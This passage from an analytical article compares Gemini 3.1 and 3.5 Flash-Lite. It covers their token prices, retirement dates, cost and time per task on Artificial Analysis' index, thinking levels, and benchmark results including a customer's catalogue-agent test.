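| 100 | Translating | $1.75 | $2.80 | 60% |

These figures assume that both models generate the same number of tokens for the same task. If the newer model uses fewer thinking tokens or needs fewer attempts, the difference in cost per task will be smaller.

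On its August price list, Google nevertheless called 3.5 Flash-Lite "our most cost-efficient GA model" (GA means generally available), almost the same label it gave 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Audio is the exception to the price rise. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite charges $0.50 per million tokens for audio input, twice its price for text, while 3.5 Flash-Lite charges $0.30 for every kind of input. With *A* audio tokens and *O* output tokens, the newer model is cheaper when

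0.30*A* + 2.50*O* < 0.50*A* + 1.50*O*

which simplifies to *O* < *A* ÷ 5. In other words, the output, including any thinking, must be less than a fifth of the length of the audio in tokens. Because the discounts are the same for both models, the threshold also holds for Batch, Flex and Priority.

An hour of audio uses about 120,000 tokens, based on the model's limit of about 8.4 hours per million tokens. A transcript of that hour, at 150 spoken words a minute, has about 9,000 words, or 12,000 tokens.

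| Output from one hour of speech | Output tokens | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 500 | $0.061 | $0.037 |
| Transcript | 12,000 | $0.078 | $0.066 |
| Transcript and a translation of equal length | 24,000 | $0.096 | $0.096 |

The newer model is therefore cheaper for most work with recorded speech, but not when it generates long reasoning or when the developer asks for several long versions of the same recording.

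### The cost of a million receipts

A company that wants to extract the shop, date, items and total from a million receipts might send 1,000 input tokens and receive 200 output tokens for each. The job would use a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. The table shows the cost without thinking tokens. The Gemini 3.6 Flash figure uses the launch prices of $1.50 and $7.50 that Google listed in July.

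| Model | Standard | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $180 | $90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $550 | $275 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $800 | $400 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (launch price) | $3,000 | $1,500 |

Running the job as a batch saves $400, more than the $250 saved by switching from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 3.1 Flash-Lite, the next newest Flash-Lite model. Thinking would cancel either saving, since 387 thinking tokens per receipt would raise the cost of the standard job on 3.5 Flash-Lite to nearly $1,770.

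At these prices, a small difference in accuracy can outweigh the difference in cost. If an employee needs 20 seconds to correct a misread receipt and earns $18 an hour, each correction costs 10 cents. The company recovers the extra $250 for 3.5 Flash-Lite if the newer model prevents 2,500 corrections, or one for every 400 receipts. If the older model already reads the receipts correctly, the company gains nothing by paying more.

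### How the price of Flash-Lite rose

Each new Flash-Lite model since the 2.0 generation has cost more than the one before. The table lists Google Cloud's text prices per million tokens and shows which models customers could still use in early December 2026.

| Model | General release | Input | Output | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2025 | $0.075 | $0.30 | Shut down on 1 June 2026 |
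| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22 July 2025 | $0.10 | $0.40 | Past users only on the Gemini API |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 May 2026 | $0.25 | $1.50 | Until at least 7 May 2027 on Google Cloud |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 | $0.30 | $2.50 | Until at least 21 July 2027 on Google Cloud |

In the year between the releases of 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite, the input price tripled and the output price rose to 6.25 times its earlier level. The largest increase came with 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cost 2.5 times as much as its predecessor for input and 3.75 times as much for output.

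Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for text. These are the same prices Google set in June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the tier above. IT Brief UK reported that Google had raised that model's input price from $0.15 and set a single output price, with or without thinking. Audio input is much cheaper on 3.5 Flash-Lite than on 2.5 Flash, where it cost $1.00 per million tokens.

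Since 1 December, the Gemini API has sent all requests for 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite and billed them at the new model's rates, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that copies software companies' announcements. The price of text has not changed for customers who were still using 2.5 Flash.

### Criticism and Google's case

In *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models* ("EOL" means end of life), a post on Google's developer forum, customers with simple, large jobs asked Google to keep the cheap 2.0 models running or announce an inexpensive successor. They used the models to read text in images, extract data and write summaries, and said this work did not require thinking. Google postponed the shutdown from 31 March to 1 June. By then it had released 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cost more than three times as much as 2.0 Flash-Lite for input and five times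 as much for output.

A second dispute began in September 2026, when Google restricted the 2.5 models on the Gemini API to people who had already used them. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite unavailable to new users*, a developer asked why Google was steering newcomers towards "significantly more expensive models" while its documentation still presented 2.5 Flash-Lite as a budget option. The developer feared the same thing could happen to any product built on a low-cost model.

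Google said the restriction would keep enough capacity for both existing and new applications. The developer had already rejected that explanation, given the size of Google's infrastructure. Capacity may still be a real reason, since chips that run an old model are not available for a new one. But the restriction also raises what new customers pay. On the receipts job, a new customer who follows Google's advice and uses 3.5 Flash-Lite pays 4.4 times as much as an established customer on 2.5 Flash-Lite.

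Google justifies its prices by pointing to quality. Kilpatrick and Gleicher (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available*, described the aim of that model as "intelligence per dollar". 9to5Google reported Google's claims that 3.5 Flash-Lite has "significantly better quality than 3.1 Flash-Lite" and scores higher than Gemini 3 Flash on tests of coding and computer use. Gemini 3 Flash costs $0.50 for input and $3.00 for output, so a customer who can replace it with 3.5 Flash-Lite saves 40% on input and 17% on output.

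Both sides have a point, but about different customers. Developers who used to need a larger model can now get the same ability for less, but the cheapest Flash-Lite model available to new customers costs more than before, which hurts those whose work an older model already did well enough.

### Retirement dates

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the cheapest of these models for anyone who can still access it. Google announced on 1 December that the model is not deprecated on the Gemini API, so past users can still pay $0.10 and $0.40 there. Google has not given a shutdown date.

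It is less certain whether customers can still use 2.5 Flash-Lite on Google Cloud. Google Cloud at one point set the model's retirement for 16 October 2026. By September the listed date was 20 October, according to another forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*. Google Cloud's price list still included the model at the end of November, but this is poor evidence that it was still available, because the list also included the 2.0 models, which Google had shut down in June.

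The developer who wrote that post ran a fine-tuned version of 2.5 Flash-Lite in batches, but according to Google's documentation at the time, fine-tuned Gemini 3 models could not use batch processing. Moving from the old model's batch price to the standard price of 3.5 Flash-Lite would multiply the cost of input by six and the cost of output by 12.5.

Customers who must process data in a particular country may also be unable to use the cheaper models. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer who had to keep processing in Canada asked whether 3.5 Flash-Lite would become available there. Google Cloud still limits regional processing for that model to the United States and the European Union. In November it added Canada and Japan for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs 2.5 times as much as 3.5 Flash-Lite for input and 1.5 times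 as much for output, before any surcharge.

For most new projects, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has the lowest text token prices of the Flash-Lite models. Google Cloud promises to support it only until 7 May 2027, eleven weeks less than 3.5 Flash-Lite, although the Gemini API may continue to offer it after that. A developer who chooses it to save money should allow for the work of switching again.

### Flash and Gemini 4 prices in December 2026

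A temporary discount has narrowed the price gap between Flash-Lite and the larger Flash models. By the end of August, Google had halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash to $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output. The same introductory price applies to 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, although the Gemini API now sends requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud customers receive the discount as credits.

Until 31 December, the receipts job costs $1,500 on 3.6 or 3.8 Flash, just under twice the $800 it costs on 3.5 Flash-Lite at the standard price. In batch, the job costs $750 on either larger model. A customer who can wait could therefore use a larger model for less money, though on 3.6 Flash this means lowering the default thinking level.

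On 1 January 2027, the prices of these Flash models will double to $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, five times and three times the prices of 3.5 Flash-Lite. The receipts job will then cost $3,000 again.

Gemini 4 Hydrogen already costs $1.50 and $7.50. It thinks at the high level by default and doesn't support the minimal setting, so even short answers are likely to include some paid thinking. Reading cached input costs 5% of the normal input price, compared with 10% for Flash-Lite. From 12 January, however, Google Cloud will also charge 1.25 times the input price to store new material in Hydrogen's cache.

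## Time and cost per finished task

Google bills by the token, and two models can use very different numbers of tokens to finish the same task. In tests that Artificial Analysis ran in July 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took about 40% less time per task than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but cost about twice as much. On a harder set of tests in November, it took nearly twice as long as the older model and cost more than three times as much. The two models had almost the same output speed throughout, and their token prices did not change.

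### How Artificial Analysis calculates time and cost

Time per task is the average number of minutes a model takes to finish one task in a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Cost per task is the average price of all the tokens it uses on one task. Artificial Analysis introduced both measures in June 2026. They come from its Intelligence Index, a composite score built from nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

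A task counts as finished when the model stops working on it, whether or not it succeeded. The averages count failed and successful tasks equally, so a model that stops early can look quick and cheap.

Artificial Analysis does not time the tasks with a clock. According to the definition Artificial Analysis gave in August, it divides the number of output tokens by the model's output speed:

time per task = output tokens per task ÷ output speed

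A model that writes half as much at the same speed takes half the time. The published figure includes thinking but leaves out the wait before the first token and the time tools take to run. An agent that sends 30 requests and waits half a second for the first token each time would take 15 seconds longer than the published figure.

Cost depends on input as well. An agent works in turns, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. Extending the formula for a single request to several turns and cached input gives the cost of a task in dollars on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite:

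*C* = Σ (0.30 × *u* + 0.03 × *c* + 2.50 × (*h* + *a*)) ÷ 1,000,000

where Σ means the sum over all turns, *u* is the number of uncached input tokens in a turn, *c* the number of cached input tokens, and *h* and *a* are again the thinking and answer tokens. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the three prices are 0.25, 0.025 and 1.50. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* describes the same kind of sum. It weights each benchmark by its share of the index, so one long coding task counts for far more than one quick knowledge question.

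A model with low token prices can still cost more per reply. *Benchmark*, a post on Google's developer forum, compared short replies from three models. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, had the lowest prices, at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. But it cost 0.150 cents per reply, about four times as much as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.038 cents, because it reasoned before answering and the Gemini models did not.

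### The cost of extra turns

An agent's model has to read the whole conversation again at every turn, including all earlier tool results. If the first request contains *b* tokens and each turn adds *d* tokens to the conversation, a task of *n* turns needs

*n* × *b* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

input tokens in total. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per turn and writes 13,000 output tokens over the whole task. The table shows the cost at Flash-Lite's prices, ignoring charges for cache storage.

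| Turns | Total input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with full caching | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 480,000 | $0.144 | $0.026 | $0.033 |
| 40 | 1,760,000 | $0.528 | $0.075 | $0.033 |

Doubling the number of turns nearly quadruples the input, which accounts for most of the cost of a long task. The time per task stays the same because it depends on the output, which doesn't change.

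Measurements of real agents fit this pattern. Wilksch, writing on a personal blog, tested several models on a task that involved finding figures in company accounts. Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 10.9 turns, 91,591 input tokens and 4,467 output tokens, or about 20 input tokens for each output token. At that model's prices, which match those of 3.5 Flash-Lite, input accounts for about 70% of the cost.

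### The July 2026 results

Artificial Analysis tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at high reasoning before its release, using version 4.1 of the index. The table also includes the two larger Flash models.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Time per task | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25 | 1.0 minutes | 20,000 | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 36 | 0.6 minutes | 13,000 | $0.09 |
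| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 2.7 minutes | – | $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50 | 1.3 minutes | – | $0.50 |

Time and cost per finished task support Google's claims better than output speed or token price do, as long as the comparison stays within the 3.5 generation. Flash-Lite generated output at most 25% faster than 3.5 Flash, but it finished the average task in less than a quarter of the time and at about 15% of the cost. However, it scored 14 points lower.

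Against its predecessor, the new model was better and quicker but more expensive.

### Why the tasks took less time

At 350 tokens per second, 13,000 tokens take 37 seconds, which matches the published 0.6 minutes. Artificial Analysis did not give a July speed for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A speed of about 340 tokens per second would fit its rounded figures, because 20,000 tokens would then take 59 seconds.

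If the older model had written only 13,000 tokens at that speed, it would have finished in 38 seconds. Shorter output therefore explains about 21 of the 22 seconds saved, and faster writing explains the rest. If the older model instead ran at the 363 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured in March and October, shorter output explains all of the time saved.

Artificial Analysis said in its headline that the time per task had halved, and it credited both token efficiency and fast output. But the reduction is 40% based on the rounded times and 37% when calculated from token counts. The speed Google advertises contributed almost nothing, because the older model was already about as fast.

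### Why the tasks cost more

Artificial Analysis attributed the doubling in cost to the new model's higher token prices, but its own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The newer model's output tokens are more expensive, but it used fewer of them, so output cost nearly the same for both models. The older model's 20,000 output tokens cost $0.030, and the newer model's 13,000 cost $0.033. Input accounts for the rest of the cost, about $0.01 for the older model and nearly $0.06 for the newer one.

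The next table changes one factor at a time.

| Step | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.040 |
| Same tokens at the prices of 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.062 |
| Output reduced from 20,000 to 13,000 tokens | $0.045 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as measured | $0.090 |

The input price rose by only 20%, too little to explain the higher cost, so the newer model must have read much more input or read less of it from the cache. If the cached share was the same for both models, the amount of input rose roughly fivefold. This estimate is imprecise because the published costs are rounded to the nearest cent, but even the lowest estimate that fits the rounded costs is an increase of about 2.7 times.

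The simplest explanation would be more turns per task, which Artificial Analysis has seen in other companies' models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model used about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor but took about three times as many turns. Without a promotional discount, it would have cost more per task than Claude Opus 4.8, a higher-tier model. For Flash-Lite, this explanation is an inference. Artificial Analysis publishes charts that break down cost by token type, but its launch article gives only the totals for the two Flash-Lite models.

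If the newer model takes more turns, it also saves less time than the July calculation shows, because that calculation leaves out the wait at the start of each turn and the time tools take to run.

### The revised index of November 2026

Artificial Analysis now uses version 5 of the index, and both models score far lower on it. The figures below come from its pages for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as of 20 November and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as of 29 November.

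| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 6 | 12 |
| Time per task | 0.8 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Cost per task | $0.19 | $0.69 |
| Output tokens for the whole index | 32.4 million | 43.8 million |

The tests became harder between July and November, and neither model became worse. The record of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shows this change in the tests. In March, The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter* reported a score of 34 for the preview version.

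| Date | Index version | Score of 3.1 Flash-Lite | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 4.0 | 34 | – |
| July 2026 | 4.1 | 25 | $0.04 |
| 26 October 2026 | Probably 4.3.2 | 16 | $0.06 |
| 20 November 2026 | 5.0 | 6 | $0.19 |

Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who keeps a gallery of model designs, stores the date and version with every score because a difference between versions can come from the tests as well as the models.

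According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, tasks that a model works through over many turns now make up 60% of the index, up from half in July. The new ones include AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated business projects with thousands of source files, in which an agent may take up to 500 turns. The largest benchmark in the July index allowed 250. Artificial Analysis found in July that even Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model than Flash-Lite, averaged 103 turns and 36 minutes per Briefcase task at its highest setting. Version 5 also tests models on changing open-source software and doing scientific work on the command line, and it drops several of the July index's sets of single questions.

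Most of the rise in cost came with version 5. Artificial Analysis still put the cost of 3.1 Flash-Lite at $0.06 per task in late October, after AA-Briefcase had joined the index in September. Two weeks later it was $0.19. The main additions in those two weeks were the software and science tasks, each with 15% of the weight. The model's total output for the index fell from 54 million tokens to 32.4 million over the same period, another sign that output does not drive the cost.

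Artificial Analysis also changed its methods, though this probably matters less. On 30 July, it revised how it calculates cost per task. It said the revision raised the estimates slightly and hardly affected how models compare. It now estimates how much input comes from the cache using current measurements instead of the rate during the original run.

### Why the newer model is now slower per task

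In November, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite produced about 29,000 output tokens per task and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite about 15,000, calculated by multiplying time per task by speed. Because their speeds are almost equal, the newer model took nearly twice as long. In July, it had produced a third less output than the older one.

This estimate assumes that Artificial Analysis still calculates time by dividing output tokens by speed, which it appears to do. The published time for 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 0.9 to 0.8 minutes between 9 and 20 November while the token count stayed the same, so the company must have recalculated the time from a newer speed reading. The speed now includes the wait for each reply, so the November times do too.

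Over the whole index, the newer model produced only 35% more output than the older one, a much smaller difference than in the weighted average. Long, multi-turn tasks make up about a fifth of the index's 5,156 tasks and questions but account for 60% of the weight, so most of the extra output must have come from these tasks.

The most likely reason is that it keeps working on difficult tasks after the older model would stop. Its higher score and higher cost both fit this explanation. Output accounts for only about $0.07 of its $0.69 cost per task, and about $0.02 of the older model's $0.19. Nearly all the rest is input. If both models used the cache equally, the newer one read about three times as much input, after adjusting for its 20% higher input price. Halving its output price would reduce its cost per task by only about 5%.

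Different thinking levels could produce some of the same effects, and neither November page gives the level used. The tests may also differ slightly, because the earlier page lists version 4.0 of one coding benchmark and the later page lists version 4.1. These gaps make the exact ratios less reliable, but a small revision to one benchmark would not explain a 3.6-fold difference in cost.

The model is still quick for its price. It took 1.5 minutes per task, compared with a median of 6.5 minutes among similarly priced models.

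### The cost of a correct result

Google DeepMind claims on its product page that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has "a stronger price-to-performance ratio compared to 3.1 Flash-Lite". The index does not support this claim if price means cost per task. In July, 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 625 points per dollar and 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 400. In November, they scored about 32 and 17.

Points per dollar is a crude measure, however, because a customer can't combine two poor results into a good one. It is more useful to include the cost of failure. If a model succeeds with probability *s*, costs *c* per attempt and causes a loss of *F* whenever it fails, the expected cost of a task is

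*c* + (1 − *s*) × *F*

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work on the command line, the newer model succeeded in 54% of attempts and the older one in 31%. At their average July costs of $0.09 and $0.04, the newer model is cheaper overall if fixing a failed task costs more than about 22 cents, which is about 44 seconds of work for an employee who earns $18 an hour. This threshold is approximate because the costs are averages for the whole index rather than for this benchmark, but fixing a failed coding task usually takes much longer than a minute.

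The older model is cheaper to use when failures cost almost nothing. If software can check each result and retry automatically, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the expected cost per correct result is *c* ÷ *s*, or about 13 cents for the older model and 17 cents for the newer one. In practice, a model often fails the same task repeatedly, and retrying then doesn't help.

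### Thinking levels

The July figures are for the high thinking level, not the default. The level can greatly affect the cost of a short request. The table below applies Flash-Lite's prices and speed to the number of thinking tokens that Batra recorded for Gemini 3.5 Flash on a simple puzzle. It assumes 300 input tokens, a five-token answer and half a second before the model starts to write.

| Thinking level | Thinking tokens | Cost of a million requests | Time per request |
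|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | $103 | 0.5 seconds |
| Low | 245 | $715 | 1.2 seconds |
| Medium | 302 | $858 | 1.4 seconds |
| High | 387 | $1,070 | 1.6 seconds |

Raising the thinking level from minimal to high makes this request ten times as expensive. The price differences between the two Flash-Lite models are much smaller. Flash-Lite may use a different number of thinking tokens than the larger model, but even 50 would more than double the request's cost.

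The amount of thinking at a given level can vary with the task. EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, tested Gemini 3.6 Flash at the low level and found that it used no thinking tokens in any of nine runs extracting structured data. Those runs cost the same as at the minimal level. The model did think at the low level on coding and tool use. If Flash-Lite behaves similarly, the low level may suit a mixture of easy and harder requests.

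More thinking also does not reliably improve answers. On EvoLink's harder set of 15 problems, 3.6 Flash solved 2 at minimal, 10 at low, 10 at medium and 8 at high. With so few problems, the drop from 10 to 8 could be chance, but the gain from minimal to low is large. A developer who switches from minimal to high may pay for more reasoning than low uses without getting better answers.

For agents, the thinking level that costs least per turn may not cost least per job. Google Cloud associates minimal thinking with a risk of stopping too early, and a run that does so has a low cost per task only because the work is incomplete. A model that plans well may also need fewer turns, which could save more on repeated input than the thinking costs.

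### Jobs that take one short call

Index averages are a poor guide for a company that wants to sort messages or fill in a form, because these jobs take one request, with no tools and no growing conversation. *Google* (2026), a test by the recruitment software company Recruitly, gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 19 office jobs, such as writing a note to a client about a candidate. The model passed 14, with an average cost of $0.0014 and a median time of 3.0 seconds. In the same month, its cost per task on the Intelligence Index was $0.19, more than 130 times as much.

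The ratios between the two Flash-Lite models do not carry over to a single call either. If both models use the same number of tokens, only their token prices matter, and a job that costs $0.0014 on the older model would cost $0.0017 to $0.0023 on the newer one. The doubling in July and the 3.6-fold difference in November both depend on how much the models read over many turns, and a single call has only one turn. The July time saving may also not appear, because a model that writes only a category name has no long output to shorten.

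A short prompt can produce a long output. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to draw a pelican on a bicycle in code, which took 11 input tokens and 14,403 output tokens. He put the cost at just under 13 cents. The same output from Flash-Lite would cost 3.6 cents and take 41 seconds to generate, slightly longer than the model's average index task took in July.

A company can fairly easily measure the cost and time per task for its own work by sending a few hundred typical requests to both models at two or three thinking levels. The Gemini API returns the number of thinking and answer tokens with each reply, and Batra's test script records these counts and the time taken. The company could then check the answers to see how many tasks the models did correctly.

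## Quality compared with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is much better than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at writing software, operating a computer and producing office documents. It is slightly better at reading charts and answering academic questions, and it often fails to pick out the right passage in a very long text. Google has not published scores comparing the two models at sorting or translating, so customers who use Flash-Lite mainly for those tasks have little evidence that the higher price is worth paying.

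### Benchmark results

Most of the results below come from Google DeepMind's model card. The banking scores are from Artificial Analysis, and the scores for Humanity's Last Exam are from the card for 3.1 Flash-Lite and Google's developer guide.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix bugs and add features in real software projects | 38.3% | 54.2% |
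| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate desktop programs by looking at the screen | 54.3% | 74.0% |
| MLE-Bench | Build machine-learning models for past data-science competitions | 22.0% | 39.2% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce professional documents, spreadsheets and slides | 642 (rating) | 1140 (rating) |
| τ³-Banking | Resolve bank customers' requests with the help of a large set of documents | 8.7% | 16.5% |
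| CharXiv Reasoning | Answer questions about charts from scientific papers | 73.2% | 74.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 16.0% | 18.0% |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | Reproduce one of eight similar passages from a long text | 60.1% | 72.2% |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | The same, with a full context window | 12.3% | 21.3% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improves most on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in work that takes many steps. On OSWorld-Verified, the share of failed tasks fell by 43%, from 45.7% to 26%. On Terminal-Bench, failures fell by a third. On CharXiv, they fell by only 5%, and the difference was slightly smaller when both models could use tools on the charts (75.6% against 76.5%).

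Despite these gains, the new model still fails nearly half of the coding tasks and five out of six banking tasks. Customers who use it for such work still need a way to catch the failures.

In multi-step tests, the model works inside a harness, a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash describes the set-up Google used in May, and Google probably tested Flash-Lite in a similar way in July. Google averaged five runs for both OSWorld-Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It allowed up to 100 steps per task on OSWorld-Verified. For SWE-Bench Pro, it used an internal version of its coding agent, Antigravity, so developers who use a different harness may get different results.

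Independent tests support the coding results. Artificial Analysis measured 53.6% for the new model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an improvement of 22.5 points. Both numbers are close to Google's figures. Vals AI (2026), another company that tests models, measured 75% on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 software repairs that is generally easier than SWE-Bench Pro.

Google's published scores leave out much of the work the model is meant for. The model card contains no test of translation or classification. Google says in its developer guide that the model reads documents more accurately, and that it follows instructions better than 3.1 Flash-Lite over long conversations, but it gives no scores for either claim.

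### Why multi-step work improved most

The Intelligence Index, on which the new model scored 11 points higher in July, shows the same pattern. Systems Analysis' wiki article *GDPval-AA v2* lists the weights of the three agent benchmarks in that version of the index as 20% for GDPval-AA, 16% for Terminal-Bench and 14% for τ³-Banking. Artificial Analysis converts a GDPval-AA rating to a fraction by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so the 498-point gain equals 24.9 percentage points before weighting.

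| Benchmark | Gain in points | Weight | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 24.9 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22.5 | 16% | 3.6 |
| τ³-Banking | 7.8 | 14% | 1.1 |

These three benchmarks account for about 9.7 of the 11 points. The other six, which carry half the weight and mostly consist of single questions, together added only about one point.

Small improvements at each step can produce large gains on long tasks. If a task takes *n* steps and the model completes each one with independent probability *q*, it completes the whole task with probability *q*^*n*. On a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 94.3% to 97.0% would raise the overall success rate from 31% to 54%, which are the two Terminal-Bench scores. A question about a chart takes only one answer, so improvements don't compound in this way.

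This is a simplification, because an agent can notice and correct mistakes. Google may also have trained the new model specifically for agent work, but the company has not described the training.

### Office work and the rating scale

GDPval-AA uses 220 tasks that OpenAI collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. One example in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to draw up a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and loudspeaker labelled. The model can search the web and run commands, and submits finished files. AI judges compare two models' files for the same task without knowing which model produced which, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings.

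Under the usual Elo formula, a model that is *D* points ahead of another should win a share of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of their comparisons. Systems Analysis gives an example from the older GDPval-AA scale in which a lead of 121 points corresponds to a win rate of about 67%, and the formula gives the same result. If version 2 kept the formula, the lead of 498 points means that judges should prefer the new Flash-Lite's work to the old one's about 95% of the time. This is by far the clearest difference between the two models.

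Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 on this scale when it introduced version 2 in June. The new model's rating of 1140 implies that judges would prefer its work to a professional's about 69% of the time, compared with 11% for the old model.

The comparison with professionals deserves more caution than the comparison between the two models. Each task asks for a single, well-specified piece of work, with no clients to consult and no later drafts. The judges are AI models, which may reward neat formatting. In OpenAI's original study, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

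Artificial Analysis has since moved the scale again by fixing one of DeepSeek's models at 1600, so the July ratings are not comparable with those on its current leaderboard.

### Recall in long texts

In MRCR v2, the model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. Eight of the requests are nearly identical, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third poem on a certain subject. The score measures how closely the model's text matches that reply.

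Google's 128,000-token score is an average over texts up to that length, while its 1-million-token score covers only texts of the full length. Part of the drop from 72.2% to 21.3% therefore comes from the shorter texts in the average, but the model is clearly much less reliable when its context window is full.

The gain at full length only brings Flash-Lite up to about the level of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that Google has replaced with 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0% on the same test, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored well below that. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 54.0%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026).

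Finding one distinctive fact in a long text is easier than telling eight similar passages apart. Contracts, medical records and customer histories often contain many similar passages, so a developer would do better to search them for the relevant pages first and send the model only those, which also costs less.

### Comparison with Gemini 3 Flash

Google says the new model outperforms Gemini 3 Flash, an older model from the tier above, on "many agentic and coding evals", and cites two of them. The table adds other tests for which both models have scores. The Gemini 3 Flash scores come from Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

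| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 49.6% | 54.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | 67.2% | 72.2% |
| MRCR v2, 1 million tokens | 22.1% | 21.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 58.0% | 54.0% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 80.3% | 74.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 33.7% | 18.0% |

Google's two examples are accurate, but Gemini 3 Flash did better on Terminal-Bench, which also tests agents and coding. Its four-point lead there is small, equal to fewer than four of the 89 tasks. The differences in chart reading and academic knowledge are more important. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, scored almost twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam.

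Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 3 Flash at 39 on its Intelligence Index, slightly above Flash-Lite's 36. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the index, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most models' scores changed by less than a point between versions. The two models' GDPval-AA scores aren't directly comparable, because the 1204 that Google published for Gemini 3 Flash is on the older scale.

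Flash-Lite can therefore replace Gemini 3 Flash for operating software and for many coding jobs, but it is a poor replacement for work that requires specialist knowledge or interpreting complicated charts. These results fit Google Cloud's advice to move only the less complex Gemini 3 Flash work better than they fit the claim in the release post.

### The thinking level behind the scores

A customer who leaves the thinking level at its default of minimal will probably not get the scores in these tables. Google DeepMind does not state which level it used for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but it was probably high. The model's GDPval-AA rating is identical to the one Artificial Analysis measured at high, and the Terminal-Bench scores differ by less than half a point. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for 3.1 Flash-Lite states that the March results used high thinking, and the older model's chart and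 recall scores in the July comparison match those results.

Google also claims that the new model significantly outperforms the old one "across thinking levels", but its release post and model card do not give separate scores for each level. A small test by a customer casts some doubt on the claim.

Return Signals makes automated customer support for online shops. One of its agents searches a shop's catalogue for suitable products, such as a jacket to match trousers the customer has already bought. Return Signals' *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost to 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports tests of this agent on both models at three thinking levels. The company gave the agent 13 separate catalogue tasks, then tested it in full conversations in which a second agent wrote the reply to the customer. The company says it used 42 conversations, but all its percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 35.

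| Model and thinking level | Catalogue tasks passed (of 13) | Conversations passed (of 35) | Unsupported claims in the catalogue tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 11 | 33 | 2 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 13 | 34 | 0 |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite, high | 12 | 31 | 6 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite, minimal | 11 | 32 | 0 |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite, medium | 13 | 31 | 1 |
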